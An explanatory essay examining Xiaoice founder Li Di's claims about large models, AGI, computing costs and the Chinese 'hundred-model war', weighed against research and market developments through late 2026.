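# Li Di of Xiaoice on AGI and China's 2023 large-model race

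## Li Di, Xiaoice and the rush to build Chinese large models

Li Di is a Chinese technology executive who for years ran Xiaoice, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014 and spun off as a separate company in 2020. In 2023, after the American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Chinese companies, universities and research institutes brought out dozens of rival AI models within months. Li, who has since left Xiaoice, criticized the rush even though his own company built such models too. He said the technology was overhyped and bigger models would not soon bring artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary). He also expected computing to stay expensive and most of the new models to end up indistinguishable.

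### Xiaoice before ChatGPT

Li's team began work inside Microsoft's Asian software centre in December 2013, and Xiaoice (the name means "Little Ice") went live on 29 May 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, which Li co-wrote with Zhou and colleagues (2018), reports that users added it to 1.5 million chat groups within 72 hours. Its designers gave it the character of an 18-year-old girl and wanted it to be a companion people would form a long-term emotional bond with, unlike assistants such as Apple's Siri, which were meant to finish tasks quickly.

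Given that goal, the team mainly measured the average number of conversational turns in a session. The designers treated each conversation as a series of decisions. At every turn the software picks a skill (small talk, music, booking a ticket), then a reply within that skill, and the team tuned both choices towards longer conversations. They averaged the length over one to six months because a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can stretch a single session while driving the user away for good. By the developer's own figures, the first version averaged 5 turns and the sixth, in July 2018, averaged 23. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues put digital assistants at 1 to 3 turns and, in their own user study, conversations between people at 9, figures that also come from the developer.

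In *Much more than a chatbot*, a profile Microsoft published, Li told Geoff Spencer (2018), "we chose to do the EQ first and the IQ later." The team threw away data from users who wanted facts or gave simple commands, and kept the data that would help build a personality. Some users disliked this at first, but others stayed and began treating the chatbot as a friend.

Xiaoice used different methods for different jobs. Early versions chose their replies from a store of existing ones, and only the fifth, in August 2017, added a neural network that composed new sentences. Other parts relied on hand-written rules or databases. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that a chatbot that had learned everything from conversations would answer a question about tomorrow's weather with "sunny" or "rainy" more or less at random. Xiaoice instead looked up the forecast for the user's location. Li was still arguing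 for "hybrid models" in 2024, though by then the phrase may have meant something different.

The number most often given for Xiaoice is 660 million users. Zhou and colleagues reported it for July 2018, but they defined "active users" as subscribed users, which could include people who had added the chatbot once and never come back. In Spencer's profile from the same year, Harry Shum, Microsoft's head of AI, spoke of 100 million friends. Three years later, Laurie Chen of Agence France-Presse still reported 660 million users worldwide, alongside 150 million in China. If those two counts measured the same thing, more than three-quarters of Xiaoice's users lived outside China, which is hard to believe. The larger number probably counts every account the chatbot had ever reached.

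Microsoft announced the spin-off on 13 July 2020, with Li as chief executive and Shum, who had left Microsoft some months before, as chairman (Microsoft, 2020). Microsoft kept a stake and licensed the technology to the new company. The new company was to keep 50 to 60 staff in China and 10 in Japan, while 130 to 140 people were expected to lose their jobs, according to Caixin's *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020). An investor who put the company's value at about $700 million told Caixin they were hesitant to invest because they had doubts about the business model.

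Other investors were less hesitant. Xiaoice raised money in November 2020 and again in July 2021, when it said its valuation had passed $1 billion. In November 2022 it announced a third round of 1 billion yuan ($138.4 million), which doubled the valuation to $2 billion (Denise Jia, 2022, *AI Startup Xiaoice Raises $138.4 Million in Third-Round Funding*). Xiaoice did not name the investors. People close to the company told Caixin that Sequoia Capital had taken part, while TMTPost's *Exclusive Interview With Xiaoice CEO Li Di* (2024) lists NetEase and GGV Capital as key backers. Li said at the time that most of the revenue came from business customers in fields such as finance, cars, retail and sports (Heather Zou, 2022, *Xiaoice Completes $138 Million Financing*). His longer-term hopes lay with consumers and with AI Beings, Xiaoice's term for artificial characters with a personality, a voice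 and often a face.

OpenAI released ChatGPT about three weeks after that funding announcement.

### Large models and the expectation of AGI

ChatGPT runs on a large model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In 2023, people usually measured a model's size by its number of parameters. Developers set the parameters by training. To train a language model, they use a program that feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across a vast body of text. A foundation model is a model trained this way for general use, on which developers can build many products.

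Inference means running the finished model to answer users. The parameters no longer change, but the network has to do a large calculation for each token it produces, so the cost grows with the number of users and, other things equal, with the size of the model. Training has to be paid for before the model has any customers. Zhang Xin, a Chinese computing entrepreneur, says in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* (Lin, 2023) that one training run for GPT-3, the 2020 model from which ChatGPT descends, took a month on a thousand chips and cost more than $12 million. People in the industry use "compute" to mean the chips and machine time for both training and inference.

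Emergence, the appearance in larger models of abilities that smaller ones lacked, was the idea that connected size with AGI. For example, a small language model may fail at nearly every three-digit addition, while a much larger one trained in the same way gets most of them right, although nobody programmed either to add. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, and could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added training on human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the model's answers to steer it towards the kind they prefer. The essay *人工智能大模型* ("Large AI models", 2023) called GPT-3 a milestone in the history of technology, but acknowledged that people still disagreed about what a "large model" was.

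This made AGI seem close. If new abilities kept appearing as models grew, and more money and chips could make them grow, then general intelligence was mainly a matter of spending. Not everyone stated the argument this explicitly, but the mood was common. In February 2023, *What is ChatGPT craze all about?*, Stephanie Li's (2023) column for the business paper 21st Century Business Herald, relayed to Chinese readers Elon Musk's remark that "we are not far from dangerously strong AI". By June, Lin described it as a basic consensus of the Chinese industry that ChatGPT marked the beginning of general AI.

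### The hundred-model war

Worry about China's access to foreign models also drove the rush. OpenAI kept its key model closed and sold access only through an API, which let other companies pay to use the model in their own software. In an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT*, Huang Minlie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, argued that China would not be able to use such a model easily and therefore had to have its own.

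The search company Baidu launched its Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, the same week as OpenAI's GPT-4, Dan Li (2023) reported for TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site. By the second week of April, so many technology companies had announced competitors to ChatGPT that state media were warning of "excessive hype", according to Nicholas Gordon (2023) in *Beijing state media warns against ‘excessive hype’ around A.I*. Li Di was therefore not alone in his doubts. In July the model makers gathered at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where Xinmin Evening News expected models from Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime, as it reported in *“百模大战”抢滩智慧未来* (2023). Its headline called the competition the "hundred-model war", the name that stuck. The phrase plays on the Hundred Regiments Offensive, a Communist campaign against Japanese forces in 1940, and state media used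 it often from 2023 on, as China Media Project noted.

Two research bodies under the science ministry published the most careful count on 28 May 2023. They found 79 Chinese models with more than one billion parameters. Gu (2023), in *人工智能大模型蓬勃发展*, reported in the People's Daily that teams in 14 provinces were building them, most often to process language. Beijing had 28 of the models and Guangdong had 20, according to Zhang (2023), in *Beijing, Guangdong Lead China's R&D of Large Language Models, Report Shows*. One billion parameters is a low threshold that OpenAI's GPT-2 had already passed in 2019, so the 79 included models far smaller than any behind ChatGPT.

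Later counts were higher. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the brokerage CLSA had counted at least 130 Chinese language models by September, 40% of the world's total, compared with 50% for the United States. The consultancy CCID also counted about 130, for the period from 2019 to July 2023. Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) reports that 64 of these appeared between January and July 2023, or roughly two a week, so about half of the "hundred models" predated that year's race.

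The models' makers made large promises. China Daily's *ChatGPT fever sparks plans for better alternatives in China* (2023) reported that Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had once headed Google in China, had announced a company that would go far beyond a Chinese ChatGPT. It would build what he called AI 2.0, which would eventually cut costs to almost zero. Lin collected the uses then on offer in seven sectors, from drafting legal documents to finding targets for new drugs, and judged most of them to be theoretical ideas for slide presentations.

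Large models had few customers. SenseTime, one of China's largest AI companies, disclosed only a little over ten for its models. Mobvoi, a voice-technology company, had announced a model called Sequence Monkey in April and filed to list in Hong Kong at the end of May, but Lin found no specific revenue from large models in its prospectus. One listed company complained that its system crashed as soon as it connected a model from a big internet firm. At a forum in Shanghai, a founder in the business said that the dozen or so language models released in the previous few months were all very similar. Li Di made a similar point half a year later.

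Some of this emptiness was due to regulation. Chinese regulators did not let the first eight approved models open to the public until August 2023, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, so a weak consumer business in June did not prove that a model was weak. But companies were still under pressure after the products were out. The Japan Times reported in September that investors were warning of an imminent shakeout, and by December, according to Caixin, the race had shifted from launching models to finding users.

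### What Li said, and when

There is little record of Li's views from the months of the rush. Before then, he talked mostly about companionship and how to sell it. In a 2018 interview on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, he compared his team to a maker of phone screens in a world without phones, which has to build the first phone itself before anyone will buy a screen. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, he told a conference that AI Beings working as digital employees would probably be the first practical use of AI to meet real demand (Zou, 2022, *AI Digital Worker Probably to Change Life For Better*).

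The only article found from February to December 2023 that gives Li's opinion is by Cheyenne Dong (2023), on the news site TechNode. It covers AI clones, which are AI Beings modelled on real people with their consent, and Li's belief that they could become a major consumer business. It does not include his views on AGI or the cost of computing. Chinese business outlets such as 36Kr and LatePost may well have published more.

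| Date | Source | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Huanqiu | Why opening an API was not enough |
| November 2018 | Spencer | Emotional skills before factual ones |
| August 2021 | Chen | Loneliness and late-night use |
| November 2022 | Zou | Business customers, relations with Microsoft |
| December 2022 | Zou | AI Beings as digital employees (speech) |
| May 2023 | Dong | AI clones as a consumer business |
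| January 2024 | TMTPost | Large models, AGI, computing costs, the shakeout |

Nearly everything on large models therefore rests on the last entry, a 90-minute interview published on 11 January 2024 in which Li looked back over the year. The interviewer was Lin Zhijia, who had also written the June survey of the industry. The article mixes quotation with paraphrase, and its tone is plainly admiring. Li also had products to promote, as Xiaoice had announced the official registration of its own large model and launched several services a week earlier. He forecast that the dust would settle in the first quarter of 2024, which had eleven weeks left when the interview appeared. He told TMTPost that he had believed this for some time, but no earlier dated statement of it has turned up. He has since said that he wanted to build large models in China in 2023 and was stopped, so the interview may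 not be a full account of what he thought during the rush.

These were his main claims in it:

- Some of what people said about large models was hype. The models were an expensive "basic capability", neither scarce nor very hard to build, and could not disrupt every industry.
- More parameters did not always make a better model, and the belief that abilities would keep emerging until AGI quickly arrived went against "scientific laws".
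- The cost of computing would stay high for a long time.
- More than a hundred large models would become undifferentiated, more of the companies behind them would leave the market, and mergers would be difficult.
- Blindly open-sourcing models would let inferior products take over the industry.
- Xiaoice would do better to sell finished products and AI Beings than to compete on the price of an API.

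## The claim that bigger models would not soon bring AGI

Li gave TMTPost almost no argument for his doubts about scale. He said only that expecting emergence to lead quickly to AGI "goes against scientific laws", and that Xiaoice had therefore chosen to develop "hybrid models".

Li named no law and did not define AGI. The missing definition matters especially in Chinese, because the usual term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or "general purpose" AI. According to a translator's note in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI that need not resemble human thinking. Li presumably meant something more demanding, since ChatGPT was already broadly capable when he spoke.

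The closest match to the law Li referred to is the "scaling law" that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models of many sizes and measured the loss, a number that gets lower as a model gets better at predicting unseen text. The loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and the next 11% cut takes ten times as much again. This is a decent reason to doubt that spending alone would bring AGI quickly. But Li overstated the law if this is the one he had in mind, because the formula sets no limit on improvement and nobody can use it to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

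Li made three separate claims, about parameter counts, new abilities and the arrival of AGI, and some have held up better than others.

### Parameter counts

Li was right about parameters, though researchers had shown this before ChatGPT came out. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared two models that took roughly the same compute to train. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on most of the tests. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended doubling the training text whenever the parameters doubled, so a developer with more compute should still build a bigger model.

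Rinna, a Japanese model from Li's team with 3.6 billion parameters, beat Meta's 65-billion-parameter Llama on a Japanese leaderboard at the end of 2023, according to 量子位's *仅4B大小可端侧部署！卡帕西预言的"认知模型"被国产做出来了* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Llama's training text was mostly English, so the result may reflect suitable training data more than model size. 创智学院, a research institute in Shanghai, advertised a similar result in March 2026, with a 3-billion-parameter model beating one with 7 billion.

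Li did not explain "hybrid models" to TMTPost. He came closest in February 2023, in remarks to the business outlet 36Kr that appear in Pandaily's *Xiaoice’s ChatGPT-Like App Starts Internal Testing*. He said that almost everything people do digitally breaks down into search, programming and calculation, and that most companies did not need a model like OpenAI's. Several small models run in sequence, he said, could do the work for less. If that is what he meant by "hybrid", it resembles the older Xiaoice, which also assigned different jobs to different components. In another interview that Pandaily quotes, he said OpenAI's real advantage was "its focus on adjusting the model". These are among his few public remarks on large models from the rush itself, and they suggest he doubted the value of sheer size early on.

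### Emergence and the choice of metric

Researchers disagreed much more about emergence. Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases of it in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). On one set of arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. They argued that nobody could have predicted such a jump by extrapolating from the smaller models.

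Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose the answer to a multiplication problem has ten digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. Here is what happens in a made-up series of six models, each larger than the one before:

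| Model | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 3% |
| D | 80% | 11% |
| E | 90% | 35% |
| F | 99% | 90% |

Progress from A to F looks steady if you count correct digits, but if you count only complete answers, A, B and C seem unable to multiply and the ability appears somewhere around E. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under just two metrics, one of which gives credit only for an exact match. When they rescored GPT-3-type models' arithmetic with partial credit, the curves became much smoother.

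This gives Li little support. If the jumps are an artefact of scoring, then ability rises steadily with size, and a developer has more reason to expect the next model to be better. The sudden jump in complete answers also matters in practice, because a customer who needs the product of two numbers has little use for an answer with nine of its ten digits correct. Schaeffer and colleagues undermined the idea that abilities arrive abruptly and without warning, but they gave no grounds for thinking that new abilities would stop appearing.

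### Q* and trained reasoning

Li was also sceptical about Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project. Reuters had reported in November 2023 that some people at the company thought it might be a breakthrough towards AGI, because it could solve school-level mathematics problems. Li told TMTPost he believed the research existed and many people were working in the same direction, but nobody had achieved it yet.

Eight months later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. 腾讯新闻 (2024), Tencent's news service, noted in an interview with Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the Chinese model company Baichuan, that OpenAI's internal name for the project was Strawberry. Reuters had reported that July that Strawberry was the new name for Q*. Wang said his team had inferred a breakthrough at the end of 2023 from talk about an OpenAI researcher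 and the board's brief removal of Sam Altman, the chief executive. Wang was guessing and Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but Q* and o1 do seem fairly likely to be linked. If so, Li was right that OpenAI had no such product in January 2024 but probably underrated how far the research had got.

The method behind o1 is reinforcement learning. In supervised training, Wang explained, developers show the model how to solve a problem. In reinforcement learning they only tell it whether it succeeded. For mathematics, a program can have the model attempt one problem many times, check the final answers and adjust the parameters to make the successful attempts more probable. This works because checking an answer is usually easier than finding one, just as it is easier to check a route through a maze than to discover it. Baichuan had tried the method on classical Chinese poetry, with a program that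 checked the number of characters, the tones and the rhymes. Wang said the model then began writing matched parallel lines, which nobody had taught it. (Elsewhere in the same interview he lists parallelism among the things the program checked, so this may not be a clean case of a new ability.)

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a clearer test with its own reasoning model, R1, which it also let anyone download. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a version called R1-Zero, which the company made by applying reinforcement learning to a finished base model with 671 billion parameters, without first showing it worked solutions. This training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's size did not change, so this is good evidence for Li's view that parameter counts do not determine ability.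 The experiment does not support his view of emergence, because the paper also reports that R1-Zero began rechecking its earlier steps without anyone having programmed it to.

### X-CoTA

Almost two years earlier, on 21 February 2023, Xiaoice had started internal tests of X-CoTA (小冰链, "Xiaoice chain"). The system split a request into steps, looked up current information along the way and showed its reasoning, which made mistakes easier to find. 量子位 reports that it had about 2% as many parameters as GPT-3, or roughly 3.5 billion. In *独家对话“小冰之父”*, a long interview with Li for the Chinese news site Phoenix, Zhao Zikun (2026) likens X-CoTA to the long chains of thought in DeepSeek-R1.

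The resemblance is mostly superficial. A developer can get a model to write out steps by putting examples in the prompt. One example might be: "Three boxes hold four pens each and Ann gives away five. 3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7. The answer is 7." The model then works through a new problem in the same style, and its parameters do not change. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), also by Wei and colleagues, reports that eight such examples were enough for a model with 540 billion parameters to set a record on a test of mathematical word problems. R1's training, by contrast, rewarded the chains that led to correct answers and changed the model's parameters to produce more of them.

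Neither Pandaily nor 量子位 mentions any training of that kind for X-CoTA, and the model's performance is consistent with its absence. Pandaily judged it as good as ChatGPT at understanding essay topics, news and factual questions but inaccurate on complicated arithmetic, the sort of problem on which reinforcement learning later helped most. Its small size may also have limited it. Wei and colleagues found that prompting for steps worked in sufficiently large models. This is a problem for Li's argument, because it means that step-by-step reasoning was one of the abilities that came with scale.

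Li's own account of X-CoTA is more modest than Zhao's comparison. He calls it "CoT+action" (CoT is short for chain of thought). He says such chains were unreliable because they reflected correlation without causation, so developers had to train reasoning into the model. The "action" part has held up better, since today's AI agents also alternate between reasoning steps and calls to outside tools. *ReAct*, published by Shunyu Yao and colleagues in October 2022, had already presented that combination, so Xiaoice was early but not first. Zhao reports that the company's top leaders did not support the project.

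### Progress up to late 2026

The argument over scale continued after reasoning models arrived. In December 2024 Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, rejected talk of a slowdown, according to TMTPost's *Multimodal Large Models on the Horizon, and the AGI Singularity Is Approaching* (2024). Eighteen months later the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) wrote in *独家专访｜苏炜杰加入OpenAI* that scaling laws were starting to reach their limits and good training data was nearly exhausted.

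A limit on pretraining, the initial training on text, would not end progress. Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero much better without making it any bigger. An October 2026 TMTPost report on a trip to North America still described models as accelerating.

Reasoning models also gained abilities that earlier models lacked. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, enough for a gold medal. The model worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. The rumours about Q*, less than two years earlier, had concerned far easier problems. This progress is hard to reconcile with any view that models would stop gaining new abilities after 2023.

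Li Di did not define AGI, and whether it has arrived depends on the definition. One speaker at the 2026 Shanghai Forum used a scale of five levels, running from chat through reasoning, agents and innovation to managing whole organisations, and said models were quickly approaching the level of agents. A researcher at a leading laboratory, quoted in the TMTPost travel report, said the job was now mainly to supervise and encourage 10,000 agents. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, however, argues that language models alone will never produce real robots, according to 钛媒体's *“AI教母”李飞飞再泼冷水* of 5 December 2026. She is objecting to language models as a complete route to machine intelligence, but AGI in the sense of matching people at intellectual tasks does not require a body.

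If by "quickly" Li meant within a year or two of ChatGPT, he was right. If he meant that AGI was still decades away, the progress since o1 makes that look less likely than it did when he spoke. That progress came from large models with a lot of further training, so it doesn't support the belief that adding parameters alone would be enough.

### Small models that forget

Li now expects progress to come from much smaller models. Nextie, the company he started in December 2025, builds what he calls cognitive models. They have about 4 billion parameters and are meant to keep ways of thinking while dropping stored facts. He told Zhao that the main line of innovation runs from chain of thought to reasoning to cognition.

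His central reason is that large models tie thinking too closely to knowledge. A model that compresses a lot of knowledge about Go develops a way of thinking about Go, he says, but can use it only for Go. He uses the Chinese word for "emerge" for this development, so he does not reject emergence as such. If thinking and knowledge were separated, a Go player's thinking could help in a business contest. He also thinks large models are best at questions with a correct answer, like students drilled for exams, while the harder problems ahead are long and have no single answer.

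The other reasons are practical. A small model can run on a laptop or a robot, where it uses the device's electricity instead of expensive rented chips. Li also wants groups of AI agents to argue with one another, but he finds that large models all tend to give the same balanced, comprehensive answer. A prompt can give a model a distinct point of view, but the effect soon wears off. He compares the model to an inexperienced actor who remembers for two minutes that he is playing a guerrilla captain and then forgets.

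Others hold similar views. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that a "cognitive core" stripped of most factual memory might need only about 1 billion parameters. According to CSET's summary, Song-Chun Zhu, who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, has urged China to explore models of human cognition and "small data" as well as the compute-heavy approach emphasised in the US.

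The evidence so far is thin. Nextie made its first cognitive model, 新程Alpha, by applying reinforcement learning to an existing open reasoning model. In June 2026 量子位 reported that the model matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 on "collective intelligence" tasks. Nextie's own team drew up the five scoring criteria, which include "dialectical depth" and how well an answer meets unstated needs, after going through academic papers from 1800 to 2020. 量子位 does not say who did the scoring, and its article reads like an advertisement. A better test would compare the open model before and after Nextie's training, on factual recall and on reasoning in fields the training did not cover. If Li is right, the recall score should fall and the reasoning score should rise.

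DeepSeek's experiments give some reason for doubt. A base model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on the AIME after DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, and 72.6% when it was trained instead on solutions written by the much larger R1. Small models can reason well, but they may get much of that ability from big ones. This may also be true of the open model that Nextie started from.

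Accounts of what the 4-billion-parameter model is for also differ. 量子位 described it in June as able to carry ways of thinking from one field to another. By September, Li was telling Zhao that models of this size were close to the thinking of a particular person or group, and that one could fully represent him in a discussion among agents. For broader ability, he pointed to an 8-billion-parameter model that Nextie was still training, which he expected to generalise better.

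## The claims that computing would stay expensive and most model makers would fail

Li's remarks to TMTPost fit together into an economic argument, though he never set it out in order. If a large model is only a "basic capability" that many companies can build, customers will choose the cheapest. The price then falls towards the cost of running the model, and nobody earns back what they spent on training. Li also expected compute to stay expensive, so companies could not count on cheaper chips to reduce their losses, and more of them would have to leave the market. He opposed this "involution", Chinese business slang for ever fiercer competition that leaves nobody better off.

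The first step was reasonable for 2023. Dong cited an estimate by the brokerage Guosheng Securities that one training run for GPT-3 cost about $1.4 million, far below the $12 million that Zhang Xin had given. Many Chinese companies could afford either sum.

Li also warned of "bad money driving out good", a phrase that comes from coinage. If the law gives two coins the same value and one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. The same can happen with AI models, but only if we assume that buyers cannot judge quality. Li did say that some of the products were in an "unverifiable state". Suppose a good model is worth 12 yuan to a customer and costs 10 to provide, while a poor one is worth 5 and costs 4. A customer who thinks the two equally likely will pay at most 8.50. The good model loses money at that price, so its maker gives up and only the poor one is left. The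 economist George Akerlof described this process for used cars in 1970. If customers can test the models first, the good one sells for between 10 and 12 yuan and its maker survives.

Open release was expected to make all this worse. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a company can sell access to one without paying to train it, and can undercut the companies that did pay. But inferior products take over only if the free models are worse than the ones they displace, and a good free model should displace worse ones.

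Li expected the situation to settle in the first quarter of 2024, and he forecast high computing costs, exits and difficult mergers for the whole year. He didn't tell TMTPost why mergers would be difficult, but one plausible reason is that a company gains little by buying a rival whose model is the same as its own.

### Price, cost and the total bill

Li had put a figure on his worry about compute costs in February 2023. *Can Chinese Companies Create the Next ChatGPT?* (He and Yang, 2023) quoted him as saying that Xiaoice handled as much conversation in a day as 14 people have in their lifetimes. He said that doing this by ChatGPT's method would cost 300 million yuan a day and more than 100 billion a year. The multiplication is right (300 million × 365 = 109.5 billion). At that rate, Xiaoice's last funding round, of 1 billion yuan, would have lasted a little over three days.

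The daily figure looks far too high. If a person speaks 16,000 words a day for 80 years, fourteen lifetimes come to about 6.5 billion words, or 8.7 billion tokens at the usual rate of 750 English words per 1,000 tokens. OpenAI was then charging about $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, which gives roughly $174,000 a day, or 1.2 million yuan. A chatbot also has to reprocess the earlier conversation at every turn, which might multiply the bill by ten or so, but most of the gap would remain. Li may have counted conversations differently or assumed a much more expensive set-up.

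A week after that article, on 1 March 2023, OpenAI cut its price by 90%, to $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, as TechNode reported. In China, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its best Doubao model at 0.0008 yuan ($0.0001) per 1,000 tokens in May 2024, which it claimed was 99% below the industry average, according to *The race to lead China’s AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024). Within about a week, Alibaba had cut some of its prices by up to 97% and Baidu had made two of its lighter models free for businesses. iFlytek also cut its price, to 0.021 yuan per 1,000 tokens, which was still 26 times ByteDance's price.

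A low price does not prove a low cost, because a large company can sell at a loss to win customers. *LLM price war sees cream rise to top* (Cheng, 2024) reported that Li Dahai, the head of the model company ModelBest, conceded that the price war was partly marketing. Providers' costs also fell. Baidu said in April 2023 that it had cut Ernie Bot's inference cost to a tenth within a month of launch, according to Dong. One common method is quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely. Storing a model with 175 billion parameters at one byte per parameter instead of two reduces its size from 350 gigabytes to 175, so it needs fewer chips and moves less data for every token.

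Li's phrase "computing power cost" could mean the price of chips or the cost of producing an answer. If the rent for a chip stays the same but better software lets it produce ten times as many tokens, the cost per token falls by 90%. Li could have been right about chips in 2024 even though answers became cheaper, as many people in the industry had hoped.

The total bill also depends on how many tokens people use. At ByteDance's 2024 price, a million chats of 1,000 tokens each use a billion tokens and cost 800 yuan. An AI agent may read files, write code, run it and correct its mistakes to complete one task. If each task uses a million tokens, a million tasks use a trillion tokens and cost 800,000 yuan. A company that moved from those chats to the same number of agent tasks would need another thousandfold price cut to keep its bill the same.

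Chinese usage has grown roughly this way. China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December 2025, according to a report by the state research institute CAICT, summarised in 凤凰网's *一天烧掉500万亿词元，价格还涨了近一倍* (2026). At ByteDance's old price, that would cost 400 million yuan a day, more than the sum Li had thought absurd for Xiaoice.

By then prices were no longer at their 2024 level. CAICT put the average Chinese price at 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 and 13.46 yuan in 2026, presumably per million tokens, compared with about 117.8 yuan for typical foreign models. Morgan Stanley's average of the output prices charged by eight Chinese companies also rose, from 12.2 yuan per million tokens in early 2025 to 21.9 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *中国模型正“走出”价格战，“走向”智能战* (2026).

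Individual prices moved a lot in both directions behind these averages. In June 2026, analysts quoted in Jiang's *AI for less* (2026) still expected price cuts to continue. On 17 August, DeepSeek raised its prices by 50% to 1,100% and began charging more at busy hours (字母榜, *智谱 VS Deepseek，两条分叉的自进化树*, 2026). In November, Zhou's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) described cuts of up to 99% over the previous six months, as well as attempts by some companies to charge more for their best models. Prices can move both ways because the models in the averages keep changing. A customer can probably still get the capabilities of a 2024 model very cheaply, while the newest models are much larger and cost more.

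Morgan Stanley's analysts gave three reasons for DeepSeek's price increase. Demand for its V4 model was strong, the company needed better margins to pay for research, and its growing use of Chinese-made chips might make inference more expensive. The last reason is close to what Li predicted, though it came two and a half years late. 钛媒体's *涨价的智谱 vs 降价的DeepSeek* also blamed high compute costs for the split that June between model makers that raised prices and others that cut them to attract developers.

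Cheaper tokens have not guaranteed profits either. Kai-Fu Lee told Bloomberg in March 2025 that OpenAI had spent $7 billion on operations in 2024 and was making a massive loss, while DeepSeek probably ran on 2% of that, or about $140 million. The 2% was his guess, and his company, 01.AI, published the interview (2025) while promoting a product built on DeepSeek's model. Li Di now judges an AI business mainly by its ratio of chip costs to revenue. He told Zhao that counting daily users or annual revenue was worthless because both ignore the cost of compute. This argument improves on his 2024 claim because it still holds when token prices fall.

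### The shake-out

The industry does not appear to have settled by the end of March 2024. In May, when the price war was only beginning, Lim cited a state-media count of more than 200 Chinese language models, up from about 130 counted the previous year, though the two counts may use different thresholds.

Companies later began to drop out. 01.AI, which Lee founded in 2023, was valued at $1 billion within its first year, according to The Information. In January 2025, Lee announced that the company would stop training very large models and concentrate on faster, cheaper ones, according to Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025). He blamed limited access to chips and difficulty raising money. Part of the team moved to Alibaba, and the two companies set up a joint laboratory but did not merge. This outcome fits Li's forecast about mergers, though it is a single case.

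Two months later Lee predicted that the Chinese market would probably shrink to DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, with room for perhaps one or two more. He said investors in both China and the United States had almost stopped backing new foundation-model companies. Several of the start-ups he left out have since done very well, according to 字母榜 and DoNews (2026), a Chinese technology news site:

| Company | Position in 2025–2026 |
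|---|---|
| 01.AI | Stopped training very large models in January 2025 |
| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong in January 2026; worth about 228 billion yuan in late May |
| Moonshot, maker of Kimi | Valued at over $20 billion in a funding round reported in May 2026 |
| Zhipu | Listed in Hong Kong; market value passed a trillion Hong Kong dollars after the release of GLM-5.2 |
| DeepSeek | Reportedly seeking 50 billion yuan in August 2026, at a valuation of 500 billion |

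A company can have a high valuation without making a profit, and valuations can change quickly. Zhipu's shares rose 32.8% on the day it released GLM-5.2 and fell 3.6% on the day it released the better GLM-5.3. Still, Li's argument implied that investors would have little reason to pay for a model maker at all. Morgan Stanley's price survey covered eight Chinese developers, including Baidu and Tencent. Eight serious competitors out of more than 200 models is a severe shake-out by most standards, though nobody seems to have counted how many of the rest have stopped. Li was probably right about the direction, but the shake-out took at least a year longer and left more winners than he expected.

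The survivors' models may still be hard to tell apart. In July 2026, Lee said in Sina Tech's *对话李开复* that China's ten best models were all decent and that it made little difference which one a company used. He sells software that runs on other companies' models, so he has a reason to play down the differences. But he is likely right about ordinary office work, where most good models can write an acceptable summary.

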